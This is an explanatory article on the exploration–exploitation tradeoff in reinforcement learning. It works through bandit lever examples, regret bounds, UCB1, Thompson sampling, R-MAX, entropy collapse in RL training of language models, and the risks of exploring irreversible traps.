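# Exploration, exploitation and learning from others in reinforcement learning

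## Rewards, transitions and the choice between exploring and exploiting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from the results of their actions. An agent is anything that makes a sequence of decisions, such as a chess program, a controller that sets the temperature of a chemical reactor, or a robot that collects empty cans in an office. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, but it is not told what the right action was. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

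The reward measures only the action that the agent took. A news site that shows a visitor one headline records whether the visitor clicked on it, but gets no data on the headline it left out. To find out whether another action yields a higher reward, an agent has to try it and forgo the reward from the familiar one. This is the exploration–exploitation tradeoff. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes it as a balance between choosing the option with the best record so far and trying new ones that may yield more. William R. Thompson wrote about the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a rigid design keeps assigning patients to a treatment even after results begin to suggest it is worse.

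### States, actions and transitions

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which describes everything in the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the position on a chessboard or the charge left in a robot's battery. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to its next state, which may be the same as the previous one. This move is called a transition. These steps repeat until the task reaches an end point, though *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that continuing tasks have no end. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps over which reward counts.

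A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. Two examples are "recharge when the battery is low, otherwise search for cans" and "search with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1".

The standard mathematical form of all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
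- a reward function $r(s, a)$, the average immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) points out that an agent that repeats an action in the same state therefore faces the same odds as last time. Without some regularity of this kind, the agent could not use past experience to make its next choice.

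An agent that knew $p$ and $r$ completely could calculate the best policy without acting, though the calculation may be enormous. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes a "possibly unknown" transition probability in its definition of the environment, and the learning problem arises when that probability is unknown. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) reserves the name reinforcement learning for this case, in which the agent lacks a model of its environment and cannot act optimally until it has explored.

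An agent may not know what reward an action gives, or it may not know which state the action leads to. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two doors. If it has a complete map but no data on whether the charger in the left-hand room works, it is missing information about a reward. If it has good evidence that a working charger exists but none about which door leads there, it is missing information about a transition. Opening a door can fill both gaps at once, but the gaps have different consequences. An action with an unknown reward puts that step's reward at risk. An action with an unknown transition also puts at risk everything the agent could have earned from its current state, because it may end up somewhere else. An action that gives no reward can still be the best one available if it leads to a state where reward is easy to get.

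### Bandits

Researchers study the simplest form of the tradeoff in bandit problems, which have no transitions. The agent faces several options, called arms, each with an average reward that it does not know. It picks one, receives a reward, and then faces the same options again. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because the agent is like a gambler choosing among machines that look alike but pay differently.

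Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the basic bandit problem. There are K arms and T rounds. In each round the algorithm chooses one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. His examples include a news site choosing headlines and a doctor choosing among treatments for a stream of patients.

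In a bandit, the agent's choices do not affect the state. The doctor's case fits this model only because each patient is new, so the drug one patient takes does not affect the condition of the next. A doctor who treats a single patient for a year has a different problem, because the first drug changes the body on which the second will act. A bad choice in a bandit reduces only that round's reward. There can be no traps, which are states that the agent cannot leave and where it can no longer get good reward. This makes bandits easy to analyse, but it also means they understate the harm a first try can do.

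### What counts as exploration

Exploitation is choosing the action that looks best given the agent's estimates from past steps and whatever knowledge its designers put in at the start. Exploration is choosing an action at least partly to learn about rewards or transitions. A single action can do both, as when pulling the lever with the best record earns reward and also refines the estimate for that lever.

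Exploration is different from randomness, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because so many algorithms explore at random. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes adding noise to the policy as a common approach. Another is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Designers add this noise to gather data, so it is fair to call it exploration. But each random draw ignores what the agent has already learned. If past pulls have established that a lever always gives a reward of 0, an agent that still pulls it at random now and then loses reward and learns nothing. An agent can also explore thoroughly without any randomness, by pulling every lever once from left to right.

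Whether an agent should explore an action that looks worse than its current best depends on its goal. *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds* first considers the goal of maximizing expected reward on the next step alone. Under that goal, the agent should always choose the action with the highest current estimate, because it expects less reward from any other. This greedy policy never tests an option that looks inferior but might be better. Exploration can be worthwhile only if later steps count too, and a small example shows how many are needed.

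### The lever example

An agent has two levers and T pulls. The known lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The untried lever always gives 1 with probability 0.1, or always gives 0 with probability 0.9, and one pull reveals which. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward on the last pull counts as much as one on the first.

1. An agent that never tries the second lever earns 0.5 on each of T steps, or $0.5T$ in all.
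2. An agent that tries it on the first step can expect $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$ from that pull.
3. After the pull it knows which lever is better. If the new one paid 1, the agent stays with it and earns 1 on each of the remaining $T - 1$ steps. If it paid 0, the agent goes back to the known lever and earns 0.5 on each. The average per remaining step is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$.
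4. The expected total is therefore $0.1 + 0.55(T - 1) = 0.55T - 0.45$.
5. Trying beats never trying when $0.55T - 0.45 > 0.5T$. Subtracting $0.5T$ from both sides leaves $0.05T > 0.45$, so T must be greater than 9.

With a single pull, exploring has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for not exploring, which is the same as the greedy case. With nine pulls, both plans have an expected total of 4.5. With a hundred, exploring has an expected total of 54.55, compared with 50 for not exploring.

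The same sum can be split into a loss on the first step and gains on later ones. The try loses 0.4 on average on the first step, the difference between a sure 0.5 and an expected 0.1. It gains 0.05 on average on every later step, because there is a one-in-ten chance of an improvement of 0.5. Eight later steps make up the loss, and a ninth gives a net gain. The levers and their odds are the same whether T is 5 or 500, so the value of exploring depends on how much time remains to use what the try reveals. An agent with a long horizon should therefore try at once. Each step of delay reduces the expected total by 0.05, because it leaves one fewer step on which to use a good lever, and once nine or fewer steps remain, the try no longer raises the expected total.

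Many reinforcement learning problems have no fixed end. Researchers then weight a reward t steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. In the lever example, the try is worthwhile when γ exceeds 8/9. At γ = 8/9, the weights sum to $1/(1 - \gamma) = 9$, which matches the earlier threshold of nine steps.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the chance of a good lever is 0.1, since a real learner would seldom know this figure. If the chance is q and nothing else changes, the agent should explore when $T > 1/q - 1$. That means it needs more than 99 pulls if q is 0.01, but only more than one if q is 0.5. Two agents with the same horizon can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to explore, because they started with different beliefs about q.

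The example is also simplified in that one pull shows whether the new lever is good. A lever that pays 1 on 60% of pulls and 0 on the rest is better than the known one, but its first pull pays nothing 40% of the time. With noisy levers, the agent has to decide repeatedly whether it has seen enough. In principle, it can still compute the ideal balance between exploring and exploiting. The method in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the agent's beliefs about the levers as part of the state and works backwards from the last step. The lever example has only three possible beliefs (untested, good, dud), so the calculation fits in five lines. For n levers that pay 1 or 0 by chance, over h steps, the number of belief states grows as $h^{2n}$. Ten levers and a hundred steps give about $10^{40}$. There are shortcuts for some special cases, but in practice most algorithms use a good approximation.

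### Regret

Total reward is a poor yardstick for comparing learners, since some problems simply pay more than others. Researchers therefore measure the reward lost in comparison with a reference policy, and call the loss regret. The reference is usually the best policy there is, though it can be something else, such as the behaviour of a human expert. For a bandit, Slivkins gives the formula

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

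Here $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, and $a_t$ is the arm the algorithm chose in round $t$. The first term is what an agent that knew the best arm from the start would expect to earn. The second is the sum of the average rewards of the arms the algorithm chose. Because the formula uses average rewards instead of the rewards received, a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce regret.

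In the lever example regret depends on which kind of lever the untried one is:

| Plan | Untried lever is good (probability 0.1) | Untried lever is a dud (probability 0.9) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | $0.5T$ | 0 | $0.05T$ |
| Try first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The averages cross at $T = 9$, but they hide the difference in possible losses that the table shows. The agent that tries can lose at most 0.5, however long the task lasts. The agent that never tries loses nothing nine times in ten, but in the tenth case it loses 0.5 on every step and never receives a reward that would expose the mistake. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces this difficulty to the learner's control over which rewards it observes. A greedy rule can work well in ordinary statistical learning, where the data don't depend on what the learner does, but in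 a bandit it can keep the learner from getting the data that would correct its mistake.

### Who makes the try

The agent thus needs to explore because its feedback is limited. Slivkins contrasts the news site with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how every other stock moved. The investor starts out just as ignorant but doesn't need to buy a stock to learn how it performed. A shop that varies its prices falls in between, because a sale at one price implies that the same customer would have bought at any lower price.

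An agent that knew the untried lever's payoff without pulling it would expect a total reward of $0.55T$, avoiding the average loss of 0.45 from trying the lever itself. It might learn the payoff by watching or asking another agent that has pulled the lever, provided that what rewards one agent will also reward the other. The average loss is only 0.45 because a dud loses the agent half a unit of reward and the known lever is still available on the next step. If the first pull could break the machine, the loss would grow with the number of steps remaining. Some agent still has to pull an untried lever before any agent knows what it does, which raises the questions of which agent must try it and how much that agent could lose.

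## What exploration costs when mistakes can be undone

In the lever example, the agent lost only half a unit of reward by trying a dud. An agent can lose far more by exploring, even when every mistake can be undone. When payoffs are noisy, it must pull the levers many times to tell them apart. Some actions become available only after a long series of correct ones, so the agent seldom gets to try them.

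### Rules for choosing a lever

Suppose an old lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a new lever does so with probability 0.6, and both give 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It has pulled the old lever 90 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and the new one 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The new lever is better but has had an unlucky start. A greedy agent would go back to the old lever and probably never pull the new one again.

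An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks at random on 10% of its steps, so the new lever has a 5% chance of getting the next pull. These random pulls eventually correct the mistaken estimate, but they continue afterwards, so the agent still gives 5% of its pulls to the old lever and loses an average of 0.1 on each. This averages 0.005 per step, or 5,000 over a million steps, so regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

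The obvious fix is to explore less as the estimates improve. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pulls so far, regret grows only with the logarithm of n, which doubles between a thousand pulls and a million. But the designer has to supply a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and that gap is part of what the agent is trying to learn. In tests of 100,000 pulls on seven bandit problems, a well-tuned version of this rule almost always performed best. No single setting worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong.

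Upper confidence bound rules don't need the gap. They add a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus is larger for arms that the agent has pulled less. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, the agent pulls every arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from arm $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $n$ is the total number of pulls. After the 100 pulls above:

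- the old lever scores $0.5 + \sqrt{2 \ln 100 / 90} = 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82$;
- the new lever scores $0.4 + \sqrt{2 \ln 100 / 10} = 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36$.

The agent pulls the new lever despite its worse record. If that lever's average stayed at 0.4, the agent would pull it 44 more times before returning to the old one. The size of the bonus comes from a standard bound on sampling error, which limits the chance that a lever's true average lies above its score to at most $1/n^4$. The score is therefore roughly the highest true average consistent with the data. A lever with the top score is either good or poorly tested, so pulling it yields reward or information.

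Thompson sampling, which goes back to Thompson's 1933 paper, uses chance instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible averages of each arm, draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. If the agent started by treating all averages as equally likely, its distribution for the old lever now lies mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and its distribution for the new lever mostly between about 0.15 and 0.7. The new lever gets the higher draw about 29% of the time. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the agent pulls the worse lever less often.

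| Rule | Chance that the new lever gets the next pull | How regret grows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | 5% | in proportion to T |
| ε-greedy, ε shrinking as 1/n | depends on the setting | with ln T, if the setting suits the gap |
| UCB1 | 100% | with ln T |
| Thompson sampling | about 29% | with ln T |

For these two levers, the UCB1 theorem gives an upper bound on regret of about 1,106 over a million pulls, while fixed ε-greedy loses 5,000. Over 100,000 pulls, the bound is 921, but fixed ε-greedy loses only about 500 once its estimates are right. UCB1 may do much better than its bound, but the advantage of logarithmic growth can take many pulls to appear.

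### The Lai and Robbins bound

No rule that works well on every problem can escape this logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{j:\, \mu_j < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_j}{I_j}$$

Here $I_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm $j$'s rewards and the best arm's, which measures how much each pull of $j$ helps to tell the two arms apart. The theorem covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every problem of the given kind. This condition excludes an agent that always pulls the old lever, which has no regret when the old lever is the better one.

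The proof compares the real problem with one altered so that a poor arm becomes the best. If the agent pulls that arm too few times, its data will look much the same in both problems, so it will also neglect the arm in the altered problem, where doing so causes large regret. To do well in both, it has to pull the arm about $\ln T / I_j$ times. For levers that give a reward 50% and 60% of the time, $I_j$ is about 0.0204, so a million steps require about 677 pulls of the worse lever, for a regret of about 68.

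This bound describes only the long run. *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) plots it beside the regret of Thompson sampling for six arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities from 0.05 down to 0.005. After 100 pulls the bound is about 75, although pulling the worst arm every time would give a regret of only 4.5.

The bound also assumes that the agent doesn't know how good the best arm is. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent with two arms that knows the higher average reward and the gap Δ but not which arm is better. Its regret stays below $\Delta + 16/\Delta$ however long it plays, which is about 160 for a gap of 0.1. This is because the agent can recognise the best arm when it finds it, whereas an agent without that knowledge has to keep checking whether the other arm might be better.

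### A lock with 20 states

In a bandit, the agent can pull any arm at any time. A lock problem instead has 20 states in a row, with two actions in each. One action advances the agent to the next state, and the other sends it back to the start and ends the episode. The agent gets a reward only when it chooses the correct action in the 20th state, which opens the lock.

An agent that acts uniformly at random opens the lock in any one episode with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576, and needs about 2.1 million actions on average to open it. An ε-greedy agent that learns only from reward does no better. Every action it has tried has given a reward of 0, so it has no estimate worth exploiting and nothing to lead it back to state 12 after reaching it by luck. Treating the lock as a bandit doesn't help either, because each sequence of 20 actions would be a separate arm, and UCB1 begins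 by pulling every arm once.

Now suppose the agent records where each action led, never repeats an action that sent it back, and heads for actions it has not tried. Each failed episode rules out one of the lock's 20 wrong actions, so the agent opens the lock by the 21st episode. If it always follows its known path to the first undecided state, this takes at most about 230 actions. On average, it guesses right in half the states and needs 11 episodes.

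The difference arises because the random agent earns no reward from a failure and learns nothing, while the agent with a record learns that a particular action in a particular state leads back to the start. This rules out every sequence that takes that action in that state. A single failure in the first state eliminates half of the 1,048,576 sequences.

### Optimism about unknown states

R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, turns this bookkeeping into a general method:

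1. The agent assumes that every action it has tried fewer than m times in a given state leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
2. It calculates the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it.
3. Once it has tried an action m times in a state, it replaces the assumption with the average reward and the transition frequencies it has recorded, and then calculates a new policy.

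In the lock m can be 1, because each action always has the same result. All 40 combinations of state and action look perfect to the agent at first. When an action sends it back to the start, that action no longer looks perfect, and the agent plans a route to the nearest combination that still does. UCB1 is similarly optimistic about poorly tested arms, but R-MAX also plans ahead. It will take 14 correct actions that give no reward to reach an untried action in state 15. This optimism is acceptable here because a wrong guess wastes only one episode. The same optimism would lead an agent to try an untested action that cannot be reversed.

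R-MAX has to recognise a state when it returns to it and keep a count for every action there. This is easy with 20 states. But a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, so a robot that treats each camera image as a state will almost never see the same one twice. Every action in a new state counts as untried, so the optimistic model assigns them equal values and the agent has no reason to prefer one. The agent needs a way to judge whether a new state resembles an old one, and a wrong judgement can make it skip a useful action or test the same thing repeatedly.

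### Language models that learn from their own attempts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token texts, far too many for R-MAX to explore. The standard training method instead samples solutions from the model's probabilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The only loss from a failed attempt is computing time, because the next attempt starts from the same question.

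This is random exploration, but the odds are better than in the lock because the model has already learned from a large body of text. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 71% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of attempts for each problem. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%.

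The other 98.4% of groups teach the model nothing about that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace this to the formula that GRPO uses to score attempt $i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the rewards produce no update. When only one attempt succeeds, it scores about +3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. Over 20 passes through the training problems, with one group per problem in each pass, the chance of drawing at least one success is about 27%.

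*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes some lost abilities to updates from other problems. These updates change the same parameters and can make the model commit to its usual approach before it has sampled the rare correct one often enough to learn it.

### Narrowing output

Researchers track this commitment through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when a single token has all the probability. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues applied three training algorithms to eleven open models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Their results closely fit the formula

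$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. As H approaches 0, performance approaches a ceiling of $b - a$. On this account a model pays for better performance with entropy and stops improving when it has none left. The fit shows that the two move together, though it does not establish that low entropy is what stops the improvement.

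Entropy falls because training raises the probability of rewarded attempts, so the model samples similar attempts more often, and those earn further reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens from better-than-average attempts as the main cause. How fast entropy falls also depends on the training settings. The training runs in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) used a setting that lets an update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further than usual, and without it entropy dropped to 0.03.

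In the same experiments, rewarding entropy directly to counter its fall made it spike after step 1,500, a sign of unstable training. Cui and colleagues had more success with methods that restrain the updates that cause most of the fall. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training library verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter model.

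### Solutions that the base model almost never samples

Lower entropy would do little harm if training removed only bad solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a large k such as 256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

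The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on six of the problems and reduces it to 0 on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 drops to 60%.

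Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model, given hundreds of attempts, was reaching correct answers by guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little of the result there. They also raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so added randomness does not recover the particular solutions that training has suppressed.

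Later studies dispute the conclusion more than the measurements. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. But a flat or falling total can hide gains on individual problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. The model became able to solve some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

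Part of that gain could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and may succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. A second experiment is less open to this objection because it compares scores over whole benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would have made no update on these problems, but their version gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the sampled wrong answers less likely. This resembles crossing off wrong actions in the lock, but the model has far more wrong answers to eliminate.

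Their results also show that much of ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. The share of training problems with at least seven correct attempts out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A method that shifts updates towards unsolved problems raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks the change was between 0 and 0.4 points, so there is clearer evidence that the method prevented the loss than that it helped the model solve problems the base model could not.

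Scale may matter too. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The model seems to have first learned to solve some new problems, then to solve familiar ones more reliably. Longer training may extend that early phase. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) for the claim that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that the base model does not solve even with extensive sampling. It also cites Wu and colleagues for the point that training cannot reinforce a solution to which the model gives zero probability.

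In practice the probability is usually tiny rather than zero, so the dispute is largely about how many attempts a training run can make. At one success in 1,000 attempts, a model needs about 63 groups of 16 on average to find a correct answer. At the random agent's odds in the lock, it would need about 65,536 groups. Even a model that finds correct answers may learn flawed reasoning from them, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model of this situation, training strengthens the correct reasoning if the base model already chooses it often enough and otherwise settles on a worse alternative. Cai and colleagues did raise pass@256 on average, but they first trained their models on a few solutions from a stronger model, which had therefore already done part of the exploring.

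## What exploration costs when mistakes cannot be undone

In the lock example, a wrong action wastes one episode. A planetary rover that drives into a crater with walls too steep to climb loses every sample it could have collected elsewhere for the rest of the mission. The size of that loss depends on how much time the rover had left. A long horizon made exploration worthwhile in the lever example, but it also increases the loss from a mistake the agent cannot undo.

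### Traps and the assumption that rules them out

The rover's crater is a trap made up of many states. The rover can still drive around on the crater floor, but no sequence of actions leads out. A state with a low reward is not a trap if the agent can still reach better states. For example, the first 19 states of the lock give no reward, but the agent has to pass through them to get one.

Most theory on exploration assumes that there are no traps, usually by assuming ergodicity. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines this to mean that an agent following a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Regular resets also prevent permanent traps, because they return the agent to its starting state no matter what has happened. If someone replaces the lever machine every 100 pulls, an agent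 that breaks it on the first pull loses at most 50 units of reward, even if the task goes on for a million pulls.

The ergodicity assumption matters because algorithms rely on it. R-MAX's optimism about untested actions leads it to a good policy in an ergodic environment. But if the environment has a trap, the action that leads into it starts out untested too, and nothing in R-MAX stops it from trying that action. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with assuming that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that makes that assumption often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different distribution, whereas one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically when the environment isn't ergodic.

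### A lever that may be a trap

Suppose the untried lever in the lever example can break the machine. It still has a 0.1 chance of being good and giving a reward of 1 on every pull. With probability q it is a trap, and the first pull jams both levers so that the agent gets 0 on every step. With probability 0.9 − q it is a harmless dud, as before.

1. An agent that never tries the lever earns $0.5T$.
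2. If the lever is good, an agent that tries it on the first step earns $T$.
3. If it is a dud, the agent earns 0 on the first step and 0.5 on each of the others, or $0.5(T - 1)$.
4. If it is a trap, the agent earns 0.
5. The expected total from trying is therefore $0.1T + 0.5(0.9 - q)(T - 1)$.
6. This is more than $0.5T$ when $(0.1 - q)T > 0.9 - q$.

If q is below 0.1, the agent should try when the horizon T is greater than $(0.9 - q)/(0.1 - q)$. If q is 0.1 or more, the agent should not try, however long the horizon is.

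| Chance of a trap, q | A try pays when T is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.09 | 81 |
| 0.099 | 801 |
| 0.1 or more | never |

The limit is 0.1 because that is also the chance of a good lever. On each later step, a good lever earns 0.5 more than the known one and a trap earns 0.5 less. If the two are equally likely, these gains and losses cancel on average, so the agent never makes up the average of 0.4 it loses on the first step. A long enough horizon always made trying an unknown lever worthwhile when there were no traps, but with traps it does so only if a good lever is more likely than a trap.

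Trying an unfamiliar lever is a serious risk even when it has the higher expected reward. With q at 0.05 and 1,000 pulls, trying has an expected total of about 524.6, compared with 500 for staying with the known lever. The agent that tries has a 10% chance of getting 1,000, an 85% chance of getting 499.5 and a 5% chance of getting nothing. The risk grows with repeated tries. If an agent tests 20 unfamiliar machines, each with a 5% chance of ending all further reward, its probability of testing them all without losing further reward is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

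The danger may also come from each pull rather than from the type of lever. Take the two noisy levers that pay 50% and 60% of the time, and suppose that each pull of the worse one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the machine. By the Lai–Robbins bound, an agent that keeps regret low in an ordinary bandit must pull the worse lever about 677 times in a million steps. Here, that many pulls would break the machine with probability $1 - 0.999^{677}$, or about 49%. The required number of pulls grows without limit as T grows, so over unlimited time the agent would be certain to break the machine.

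### Heaven or Hell

These calculations require the agent to know q. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens when the agent has no such knowledge. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot tell beforehand which is which, and it cannot switch afterwards.

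Suppose that Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and that an algorithm chooses action 1 with probability $p$. If action 1 leads to Hell, the algorithm's expected regret over $T$ steps is $pT$. If action 2 leads to Hell, it is $(1 - p)T$. One of these is at least $T/2$ for any value of $p$, so no algorithm can guarantee to lose less than half of the available reward on average. In a bandit, the agent would receive a reward of 0, switch to the other arm and lose only one unit of reward. Here the agent learns which action is better only when it can no longer switch, so more memory or computing power would not help.

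A third, safe action does not remove the problem. In the lever example, an agent that never tries the new lever has a regret of $0.5T$ if the lever is good, and one that tries it at once has the same regret if it is a trap. An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of about $0.25T$ in both cases. This is roughly the lowest regret that any agent can guarantee, and it still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

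An algorithm therefore needs some further assumption before anyone can prove that it will do well. Plaut and colleagues group the options found in the literature as follows:

- All errors are recoverable, because the environment is ergodic in the sense above or because someone resets the agent.
- The agent has prior knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe or one policy that is entirely safe.
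- The agent can get help, which is the assumption behind their own algorithm.

Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring regret against the best policy from the agent's current state, regardless of how the agent got there. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad.

### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

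Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting even this lenient standard is dangerous. They consider an agent that acts forever in one environment, without resets, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 on each step. The environment can be any whose probabilities a program could compute to any desired precision, including environments with traps, rules that change over time, or states that never repeat.

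The value of a policy π after a history $h_{<t}$, written $V^\pi(h_{<t})$, is the weighted average of the rewards that the agent can expect from then on, with less weight on distant ones. $V^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \right] = 0$$

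with probability 1. In other words, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is much easier than keeping regret low, which requires it to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
2. In its actual environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
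3. It follows that the agent tries everything it keeps having the chance to try, infinitely often.
4. If one of those things has a real chance of destroying the agent, it eventually does so, unless the opportunities come to an end.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, which is proved by contradiction. Suppose that the agent has jumped off a wall three times and never does so again, although it keeps passing walls. A second environment could be identical except that a fourth jump brings maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes a fourth jump, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, jumping has a value of 1, and the No Heaven assumption keeps the value of the agent's actual behaviour below that, so the agent is not optimal. But the second environment is computable, and the first premise requires the agent to be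 optimal in every computable environment. The agent must therefore jump a fourth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later jump.

This applies to any course of action that a program could carry out, for any number of steps, starting from any situation that recurs forever and that a program could recognise. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving N separate tries is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^N$. For ε = 0.001, the bound is about 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.0045% after 10,000, and it approaches zero as N grows.

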